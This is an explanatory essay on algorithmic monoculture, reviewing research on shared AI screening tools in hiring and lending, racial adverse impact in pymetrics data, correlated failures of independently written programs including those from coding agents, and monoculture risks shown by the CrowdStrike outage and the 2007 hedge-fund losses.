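The games also differ from the language models that some employers now use to read résumés. Kim and colleagues simulated that kind of hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If each firm chose at random, the share of applicants with no interviews would be 0.75ⁿ for n firms, or about 6% for ten. The researchers found a somewhat higher share when all the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they used a random mix. They call this share the systemic exclusion rate, but it measures systemic rejection, since they didn't model how many jobs there were or who took them. They also didn't model how well each applicant fitted the job.

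Regulators can't easily tell who is rejected everywhere from the data they already collect. In the US, large employers report the demographics of their staff each year, but the reports don't link one person's applications to different firms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' data. They warn against relying on market share instead, because one company's models may give different results and different companies' models may reject the same people.

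### Racial gaps that disappear in the average

Under US guidelines, a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a racial group if it selects that group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics met this standard when averaged over all positions. Bommasani and colleagues applied the standard separately to each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

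| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended, all positions | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how an average across jobs can hide racial disparities. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the average cancels out the two patterns. At the affected positions, pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants if it had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group.

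The gaps appeared even though the games didn't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers think the true extent of the gaps is greater. They recommend that auditors check each position separately, but the official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to tell vendors to merge data from many employers.

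These results don't depend on knowing who was qualified. They show adverse impact, which is enough to begin an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The results aren't evidence that sharing a vendor caused the gaps, since 156 employers with 156 different vendors could have had the same gaps. But because these employers shared a vendor, all the gaps could be found in one dataset.

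### The same number of people without jobs

Hedden and Raghavan object to the emphasis on screening because, in their view, passing it matters mainly if it leads to a job. They grant that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, and that a human's attention might be valuable in itself. But someone who never learns that a recruiter read her application gains little from it. They therefore ask how a monoculture changes who gets jobs. To make the test as severe as possible, they imagine that an algorithm ranks all the candidates and firms hire straight from the list.

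Even then, rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, whom the first rejected. When the number of jobs is fixed, as in the earlier example of three employers with 20 jobs each, sharing a ranking doesn't change how many people go without work.

Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6, or 36, possible pairs:

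| Firm 1's first choice | Rankings for Firm 1 | Rankings for Firm 2 in which C misses out | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (those with B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (those with A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs. That is one third, the same as 2 out of 6.

C has the same two-thirds chance of a job under both systems only while nobody knows anything about the rankings. Suppose C finds out that Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C. If Firm 2 uses the same ranking, B will certainly get a job and C will not. If Firm 2 has its own ranking and is equally likely to prefer B or C, each has a 50% chance. Separate rankings would therefore improve C's chances only by reducing B's.

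This matters for Creel's contractualist argument, which requires an alternative that does more than exclude someone else instead. B could object to separate rankings as reasonably as C objects to the shared one. If B is better qualified than C, B's objection seems stronger. If they are equally qualified, like Alice and Juan, C can still argue that an equal chance would be fairer than certain rejection. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this argument helps in most hiring, because candidates are rarely equally deserving. They add that even if the ideal were to give one candidate a 90% chance and another 10%, giving the first the job outright would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

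### Groups and repeated rounds

A shared algorithm isn't necessarily more likely than separate ones to shut out a whole racial group. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, a group gets no jobs only if all its members are in the bottom ten. With separate rankings, a group can get no jobs even if some firms rank its members higher, because a person can go without a job even when every firm ranks her second, as long as each firm has a different first choice.

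Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group depends on how the algorithms rank groups. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If none does, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could by accident. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the risk is equal. The pymetrics models fit neither extreme, since those for about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants and no group failed everywhere. A regulator would have to measure the gaps between groups in the market it is concerned with.

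The same people might also go without work year after year. Suppose all jobs last one year and everyone then reapplies. If firms share a ranking that never changes, it leaves out the same people every year. If firms have separate rankings, who misses out can depend on the order in which they hire. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, and each firm hires one person. If Firm 1 goes first, A and C get jobs. If Firm 2 goes first, A and B do.

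Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that outcomes under separate rankings can be surprisingly rigid. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and hires A, while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A and hires C, so B misses out. The next year, both firms reverse their rankings, and B misses out again. Under a shared ranking, any change in who is at the bottom changes who goes without a job.

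They reply similarly to the worry that people can't improve their prospects between applications. That would be true if a platform scored each person permanently, but they regard a system that looks only at unchangeable features as a caricature. Pymetrics was close to that caricature for much of a job search, though, because someone who failed in January and spent the spring taking courses would still have the same game results in the autumn. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that long unemployment can reduce a person's chances of an interview, so a year of rejections may make the next year's search harder. Whether the same people lose repeatedly therefore depends on how often the vendor reassesses them, which a buyer can ask about and set in the contract.

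### Where the number of places is not fixed

The reply depends on employers filling their vacancies, and a shared evaluator can prevent this. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that see the same scores, simultaneously choose whom to interview and can each interview only a limited number of people. If they all interview the top scorers, they compete for the same few people and some jobs stay empty.

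Suppose three firms can each interview ten people. The ten best candidates each have a 60% chance of passing an interview, and the next 20 each have a 50% chance. If all three firms interview the same ten and always agree about who passes, they hire six people between them on average. If they interview the same ten but their decisions are independent, they hire about nine. If they divide the 30 candidates between them, they hire 16.

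Firms that anticipate the competition will spread out, for instance by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of candidates but skipping the second. Baek and colleagues show that this can bring total hiring close to the best possible level. But firms need to know how many others are interviewing each candidate. They are unlikely to learn that from their own records, because it could take hundreds of observations, so the platform would have to tell them.

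Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge congestion as a small caveat, but it also weakens their argument that milder forms of monoculture are probably fairly harmless if the most extreme form is. In their extreme case, firms hire one after another and each sees who is left. Real firms that share a screening tool and interview at the same time are a milder monoculture, yet they may leave more jobs empty. If they return to the list until every job is filled, the number of people without work is again the same, but the search takes longer.

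Outside hiring, the reply does not always apply. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They think lending is more like hiring, because lenders have a limited amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This may understate the harm of monoculture, because a bank that finds too few applicants it considers safe can buy government bonds instead. A shared mistake about borrowers could therefore reduce the total number of loans.

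| What the person is seeking | What limits the number of approvals | Does the fixed-number reply work? |
|---|---|---|
| A job | Vacancies | Yes, if employers keep looking until they fill them |
| A university place | Places on the course | Mostly |
| A first interview | Each firm's interview slots, but several firms may interview the same person | No |
| A loan | Lenders' funds, which they can also invest elsewhere | Only partly |
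| A basic bank account | Almost nothing | No |

The arithmetic of the three employers with a fixed pass mark also applies to the last case, so many more people go without an account when three banks share an evaluator than when the banks judge independently. Some of the extra approvals from independent banks would be mistakes, since a fraudster would also get three chances. But an honest person whom all three refuse can make the contractualist complaint in its strongest form, because giving her an account wouldn't take one from anyone else.

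## Estimating what a shared evaluator does to the quality of decisions

An employer choosing a screening tool mainly wants to know whether it will pick better people than its recruiters do, and can test this on past applicants. But the result may not hold once rival employers use the same tool, because they will then all make the same mistakes and compete for the same people. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the effect of sharing a tool, and their results range from a small gain to a large loss, depending mostly on whether the evaluators' errors are independent and whether firms can pool what they know.

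### Two firms and a slightly better algorithm

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy an algorithm's. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

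Suppose, in an invented case, that there are two equally good candidates and one weak one. The recruiters and the algorithm can't tell the good candidates apart, and they place the weak one as follows:

| | Weak candidate first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's recruiter | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Algorithm | 0% | 34% | 66% |

The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters. If both firms use their recruiters, the first to hire gets a good candidate 90% of the time. In the other 10% it takes the weak candidate, so the second firm is certain to hire a good one. Otherwise the second firm chooses between one good candidate and the weak one, and its recruiter ranks them correctly 75% of the time (the 60% plus half of the 30%). The second firm makes a good hire with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 77.5%. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each has an 83.75% chance of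 making a good hire overall.

If both use the algorithm, the first firm always makes a good hire, but the second does so only when the weak candidate is last, which is 66% of the time. The average is 83%. The same method gives a firm's chance of a good hire in the mixed cases:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiter** | 83.75% | 82.5% |
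| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 92.35% | 83% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The average in the example is highest, at about 87%, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm would then gain half a percentage point by switching to it too.

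Their general result needs two conditions. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first and second candidates in π. The first condition is

**E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0**

The first condition is that when two rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that has two jobs to fill. It hires the first person on its list, then can either hire the second or meet again the next day and make a new list. If the condition holds, it should meet again. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm leaves better people behind.

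The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter. Now improve the algorithm until the firm is indifferent between the two. Write U_H for what a firm expects when it hires first with its recruiter, and U_AH or U_HH for what it expects when it hires second with its recruiter after a rival has used the algorithm or a recruiter. W_AA and W_HH are the total values of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm or both use recruiters. At the point of indifference,

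**W_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = W_HH**

The inequality is the second condition. If the algorithm improves a little more, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still lower than with two recruiters.

The harm occurs only when the algorithm is a little better than the recruiters. Suppose the algorithm in the example never ranks the weak candidate first. Both firms then adopt it if it ranks that candidate last more than 65% of the time, and sharing it is better than using two recruiters if it does so more than 67.5% of the time.

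The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing the algorithm can reduce the total value by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way to generate random rankings, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use separate, equally accurate ones. With 15 candidates and another common type of error, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

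### Many firms and the size of their worst mistakes

The loss from sharing can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which each applicant has a true value v and each firm sees v plus some random error. There are fewer jobs than applicants. The market settles into a stable matching, which means that no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. With equally sized firms and applicants who have no general favourite among them, every firm ends up with the same pass mark, P. An applicant gets a job if

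- **v + X > P**, when all firms share one evaluation with error X, or
- **v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P**, when m firms evaluate independently.

The pass mark is higher under separate evaluation, because applicants have more chances to score well and the number of jobs is the same. Applicants therefore compete on their best scores. Whether the right people are hired depends on how large the evaluators' rare, extreme errors can be.

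Suppose Dana's true value is 70 and Omar's is 60, and each score can be off by up to 20 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. If each applicant is scored once, Omar beats Dana 28% of the time. If 25 firms score them independently, each applicant will almost certainly get at least one score close to 20 points too high. Dana's best score will then be near 90 and Omar's near 80, and Omar's best will beat Dana's less than once in 1,000 times. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100%, even though each firm is as inaccurate as before and the firms share no information. If all the firms use one evaluation, adding firms doesn't improve the selection.

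This result holds for errors with light tails, such as normally distributed errors, where the largest of many errors is fairly predictable. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove the opposite for errors with long tails, where the largest error can be almost any size. If an occasional firm overrates an applicant by 50 points and another firm by 5,000, the jobs go to the applicants who were overrated the most. With enough firms, ability no longer affects an applicant's chance of getting a job. Exponentially distributed errors lie between these cases, and in a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, adding colleges barely changed who got in.

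An employer should therefore consider both how often the evaluators in its market make mistakes and what kind of mistakes they make. Having many separate evaluators helps if they misjudge people by modest amounts, but may do harm if a candidate can completely fool one of them. If each of 25 employers independently has a 5% chance of accepting an impostor's fake degree, the impostor has a 72% chance of getting past at least one.

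Real models don't make independent errors, so Peng and Garg also ran a test on US census records. They treated people with incomes above a threshold as the good applicants, and trained 45 simple models, each using a different pair of ten facts about a person. They then drew 50 sets of five from the 20 most accurate models, and gave five firms 1,000 jobs each to fill. With Texan data, in 47 of the 50 sets, the firms chose better when each used a different model than they would have by sharing any one of the five. With Californian data, this happened in only 19 sets, although in 44 the separate models beat the average result of sharing one of the five. The test probably favoured variety, because models that use different facts draw on more information between them than five vendors who all read the same résumés would.

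### Why successful applicants may prefer a shared evaluator

Sharing an evaluator can benefit the applicants who get jobs. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone who passes the shared evaluation passes at every firm, so they can choose their favourite. If firms judge separately, the same person may get an offer only from their fifth choice. In all 50 sets in the census tests, applicants who got jobs got them at firms they liked better when the firms shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan add that several offers may let a candidate bargain for higher pay.

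A strong candidate may be more likely to get her first choice of job under a shared evaluator but less likely to get any job, since one bad score rules her out everywhere. Whether she should prefer a shared evaluator depends on how much she fears unemployment.

Researchers who study school admissions already knew of a similar effect. When a school has more applicants than places, a lottery can decide between otherwise equal children. A city can give each child a single lottery number that all the schools use, or a separate number at each school. A single number gets more children into their first choice. With separate numbers, two children can each end up at the school the other wanted. A single number prevents this because the child with the better number would get the place she preferred. Neither child is the wrong choice in a school lottery, because their claims are equal. In hiring, it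 can matter a great deal who gets the job, so the gain in first choices has to be weighed against the loss of accuracy.

Separate evaluation also rewards people for sending more applications, since each one is another chance at a high score. Under a shared evaluator, extra applications don't improve an applicant's chance of a job. Peng and Garg point out that US students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared college application form, in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. A shared evaluator removes the advantage of sending more applications, but it also removes the second chances of low-income applicants whom the first college misjudged.

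### How much firms can lose by choosing freely

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the damage from a shared algorithm is limited because firms don't have to use it. If every firm relies on one tool that overlooks good people, a rival can profit by finding them in another way. Hedden and Raghavan cite an earlier version of a proof in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026). The paper extends the two-firm model to any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. It proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2, which means that the worst equilibrium (a situation in which no firm gains by changing its choice alone) has at least half the value of the best possible arrangement.

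The argument compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. For each person a firm hires in the best arrangement, either a firm with an earlier turn has already hired that person in the equilibrium, or the person is still available when the firm's turn comes. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium has captured at least half. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half, and each firm could expect to get at least its share of that value by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

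In the invented two-firm case, the best average was about 87% and the equilibrium was 83%, so the ratio is only 1.05. The ratio can get close to 2 in an extreme case. Suppose two candidates are valuable, one slightly more than the other, and a huge number are worthless. One vendor always ranks the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both valuable candidates somewhere near the top, so firms that all use it will hire both. Every firm may still stay with the first vendor, because none gains by switching alone. Both arrangements here are monocultures, so the bound measures the loss from selfish choices in general, and the remedy may sometimes be a different shared tool.

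The proof depends on a condition that Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. Take any two candidates and any two places in a ranking, and fix everyone else's position. The ranking must be at least as likely to put the two in the right order as in the wrong one. Most standard models of ranking errors satisfy this, but a tool that is biased against a group may not. If the right order can be as little as (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes

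**1 + 1/(1 − δ)²**

At δ = 0.2 this is about 2.6, and at δ = 0.5 it is 5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Even a bound of 2 is only modestly reassuring, because it allows half of the value to be lost. It also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan pointed out that if some workers cost more than they produce, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss, and then no ratio limits the damage. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a hospital that might hire a dangerous surgeon. It also compares only the tools that remain, so it doesn't count recruiters with independent judgment who have left the market.

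### Competing for the same interviews

The models so far let a firm that loses its first choice move on at once. But as the earlier example of three firms with ten interviews each showed, firms that share a ranking can waste interviews on the same few people. Baek and colleagues calculate how much this costs. Suppose n firms interview someone who has a probability s of passing, and she accepts one of her offers at random. Each firm's chance of hiring her is

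- **s / n**, if the firms always agree about whether she passed, or
- **(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / n**, if they decide independently.

If three firms always agree, a candidate with a 90% chance of passing therefore gives each firm only a 30% chance of a hire. A firm would do better to interview someone with a 40% chance of passing whom no other firm has noticed.

If every firm interviews the top scorers without considering what the other firms will do, the loss can be far larger than in the two-firm model. As the share of applicants each firm can interview shrinks toward zero, the total number of hires under strategic choice approaches the total under this approach multiplied by the number of firms. With ten firms, the difference approaches a factor of ten, because ten firms interviewing the same few people hire about as many as one firm would. If firms can keep adding interviews until they reach a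 hiring target, those that all start with the top scorers eventually reach it, but they need far more interviews than firms that spread out.

This result measures the number of hires, not their quality, so the loss is different from the one in the other models. A more accurate shared ranking won't prevent this loss, because every firm would still call the same top-ranked people.

### One evaluator built from many

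To see how well their proposed remedy, an ensemble, would work, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation added an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

1. Every firm uses the same single evaluation.
2. Each firm uses its own independent evaluation.
3. Every firm uses the ensemble, here the average of all those independent evaluations.

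They ran this once with firms hiring one person each in turn, and once with firms filling ten jobs each at the same time. In both versions, and for every number of firms they tried, the ensemble produced the best hires. Separate evaluations were almost as good, and the single shared evaluation was noticeably worse.

The ensemble makes better decisions because it averages the evaluators' scores, whereas in a market with separate evaluators, one high score can be enough to get a candidate hired. Suppose three firms score Dana at 68, 74 and 69, and Omar at 55, 58 and 76. Omar may get a job ahead of Dana because he has the highest single score, but an ensemble would rank Dana first because her average is about 70 and his is 63. Averaging should help most when evaluators occasionally make enormous mistakes, which is also when separate evaluation does worst. Peng and Garg note that, with enough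 evaluators, comparing average scores will identify the better of two candidates as long as the errors have a finite mean, whereas comparing their highest scores may not.

The size of the gain depends on how independent the errors are. By the earlier formula for effective votes, 25 evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to only about 2.4 independent ones. If each has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging them reduces it to 0.33, compared with 0.1 if their errors were independent. Correlation also reduces the advantage of separate evaluators over a single shared one. Hedden and Raghavan make this objection to both the two-firm and the many-firm models, which assume that separate evaluators err independently.

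They acknowledge a practical weakness in their own solution. If one employer uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a central vendor would have to collect both for every candidate, and each might add too little to be worth the cost. If the separate evaluators are hiring managers, the vendor would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automation. Firms might also stop paying for new information if their competitors immediately benefited from it. The simulation shows that a very good monoculture is possible, but it gives little reason to expect a vendor to build one.

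### Options that nobody tries again

A shared evaluator can also prevent people from discovering that it is wrong. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rank her lower. Fewer recruiters then see her, and the platform gets no evidence that it misjudged her. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the strongest objection to monoculture. They study it with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which people repeatedly choose between two options without knowing how often each one succeeds.

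In their version, option 1 succeeds with probability μ₁ and option 2 with a lower probability, μ₂. Everyone starts with the same small number of trial results for each option. People then arrive one at a time and pick whichever option has the better average so far. Under monoculture, each person sees all the earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to k separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus the initial trials. At the end, an observer who sees all the results compares the two averages, and the system has failed if option 1's average isn't higher.

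A group fails when a run of bad luck makes people stop choosing option 1, so that its average never recovers. Let w be the probability, given the initial trials, that a group gets permanently stuck on option 2. In the long run, monoculture fails with probability w. Polyculture fails only if every group gets stuck, because a single group that stays with option 1 will produce enough results to reveal how good it is. With k groups, that probability is at most wᵏ. If w is 0.2, one group fails 20% of the time, while five separate groups all fail at most about 0.03% of the time. Averaging over all the possible initial trials gives the theorem that, after enough people have chosen, monoculture is more likely to fail than polyculture.

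The initial trials limit this benefit because every group shares them. Suppose option 1 succeeds 60% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone starts with two trials of each. There is a 12% chance that option 1 fails both trials while option 2 succeeds at least once. Option 1's average is then zero and option 2's always stays above zero, so no group ever tries option 1 again, and a thousand groups would do no better than one. Vendors who train separate systems on the same historical data could have the same problem.

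The theorem describes what an observer who sees every group's results could learn, but most people in the model don't see them all. Each separate group has the same probability w of getting stuck as the single group under monoculture, so the average share of people using the worse option in the long run is also the same. Separate evaluators improve outcomes only if someone eventually compares their results and tells the stuck groups which option is better.

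A shared evaluator can also avoid the problem by exploring deliberately. One well-known method ranks options by estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that little-known options get tried. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which this method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that chose the highest estimates. Users may resist it, since they don't want to buy a worse car to help future customers. But large platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment on their users to some extent, and people with unusual tastes provide some exploration without any deliberate experiment.

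Hiring forces some exploration too, because two firms can't employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, with each firm hiring the best remaining candidate on its list in every round. Firms with separate evaluators still hired better people than firms sharing a single evaluator, and an observer could better identify the best candidates afterwards. Firms sharing an ensemble hired significantly better people than either, and an observer could identify the best candidates about as well as with separate evaluators.

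Part of polyculture's advantage in this simulation comes from extra data. Under polyculture, each firm began with its own five trial results per candidate, while under monoculture all the firms shared one set of five. The simulation also lets every firm see how its rivals' employees performed, which real firms rarely can. Without that information, separate employers would learn more slowly, and each might keep overlooking people who had done well elsewhere.

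### Running the comparison on past cases

None of these models can supply a percentage for a particular industry, but an institution or regulator can adapt Peng and Garg's census test. The test needs past cases with known outcomes, such as employees' later performance or whether borrowers repaid, and scores for those cases from several tools and, if possible, several people. The institution or regulator can then simulate filling the same number of places in three ways: every decider uses the most accurate tool, each uses a different one, or all use the average score. The scores will reflect the evaluators' actual correlations and extreme errors, so neither has to be assumed. Repeating the simulation with a limit on interviews per firm would show how much congestion adds.

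The main gap in such a test is that outcomes exist only for people whom someone accepted. If every recruiter and tool has always turned down a certain kind of applicant, the records can't show how good those applicants would have been, and an employer would have to hire a few of them to find out.

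## Testing for failures that spread because everyone relies on one judgment

A test on past cases shows how many mistakes to expect on average, but an institution may also need to know how many could happen at once. Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each decide one case a day, and each is wrong 1% of the time. They make ten mistakes a day on average, whether they judge separately or share one AI system. If their errors are independent, they make between 3 and 20 mistakes on nearly every day. If they share a system that, on a given day, is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, they make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 mistakes on the other day.

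### Why the average hides the worst day

The variance of the number of errors is

**np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]**

where n is the number of deciders, p is the chance that each is wrong, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. Each decider alone contributes p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds r times that amount, because correlated errors tend to occur together. The bracket is the same expression that reduced nine language models to about two effective votes. For the 1,000 offices:

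| Correlation | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

With this many deciders, even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. An auditor comparing only two offices would probably miss a correlation that small.

The correlation still doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. Suppose that on one day in ten, each of the 1,000 offices has a 10% chance of being wrong, and on other days none is. Bad days then bring about 100 mistakes, and rarely more than 130. Now suppose the offices nearly always err independently, but on one day in 1,000 a shared fault makes all of them wrong. If the average is again ten mistakes a day, the correlation is about 0.1 in both cases, but the worst day brings nearly ten times as many mistakes in the second.

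A single claimant has a 1% chance of a wrong decision whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation matters to the institution, however, if losses grow faster than the number of errors. If damage is proportional to the square of the number of errors, it averages about 110 units a day when errors are independent and 10,000 when they are perfectly correlated.

Correlation between errors also matters when repair capacity is limited. A team that can correct 20 decisions a day will almost always keep up with independent errors, but it will need 50 days to correct 1,000 mistakes that arrive together. Correlation is most dangerous when decision-makers react to one another, because one failure can then cause the next.

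Correlation sometimes helps. The impostor with a fake degree had to fool only one of 25 employers, and would be much less likely to succeed if either all of them were fooled or none were.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tried to prevent shared software failures by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs.

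*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before all of them ran on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

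Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred across both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of them too. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

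*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

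The researchers then let every possible panel of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, since the average for the other 47 was about 173. About 68% of panels never failed. But those that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their three members usually shared a mistake, which voting does little to correct.

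A test that finds no shared failures can't rule out rare ones. If two systems never fail together in a million trials, the true rate of shared failure could still be as high as about three in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. An institution therefore has to look directly for common causes, such as an ambiguous instruction that every system receives.

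### One operating system, one update

Security experts have warned of the same danger on a much larger scale. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attack at the same time. Worms made this worse, because each infected computer went on to attack others. *CyberInsecurity* also distinguishes redundancy from diversification, because a spare computer protects against a random breakdown but not against an attack that works equally well on the spare.

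Dave Aucsmith replied in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to run and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, had second thoughts about the 2003 warning he had co-written. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but pointed out that the Storm worm infected only one to ten million of its more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. He added that a firm with two operating systems gains little variety and needs more expertise. The firm may even be less secure, because an intruder can get in through the weaker one, much as the impostor needs to fool only one employer. Rosenzweig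 (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, considers the risk manageable for most systems but not for those of the US government.

Schneier's first point probably applies to AI too. Two hospitals that use the same model may give it different records and instructions, and have different staff checking its work. These differences, as well as the shared model, affect how similar their decisions are.

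Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, defend automated diversity as a compromise. Everyone runs the same software, but each copy's internal layout is rearranged so that an attack that depends on one layout fails on the others. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista for a similar reason. Rearranging the layout helps against attackers, but not against an error in what the software is meant to do, because the copies still give the same answers.

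A faulty update, not an attack, caused the outage of July 19, 2024. The security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers an update with 21 input fields, but the software on those computers expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed the system. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than eight million Windows systems went into reboot loops.

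CrowdStrike checked its updates, but its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that a bug in the checking tool let the faulty file through. The company trusted the new update partly because four others of the same kind had worked properly in March and April. Millions of machines therefore depended on one check as well as one file. A customer whose backup computer ran the same software would probably have lost both computers.

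### When deciders react to one another

In financial markets, a shared rule can turn a small fall into a crash, even if the rule is sensible for each fund on its own and no one's system has a fault. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 3% of its starting value. If every fund sells once the price is down 5%, a 5% fall makes all ten sell, and the total fall is 35%. If the funds instead sell at falls of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 8%, and no other fund has to sell.

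Something like this seems to have happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days. Probably at least one large fund sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares the others also held, which forced them to sell too.

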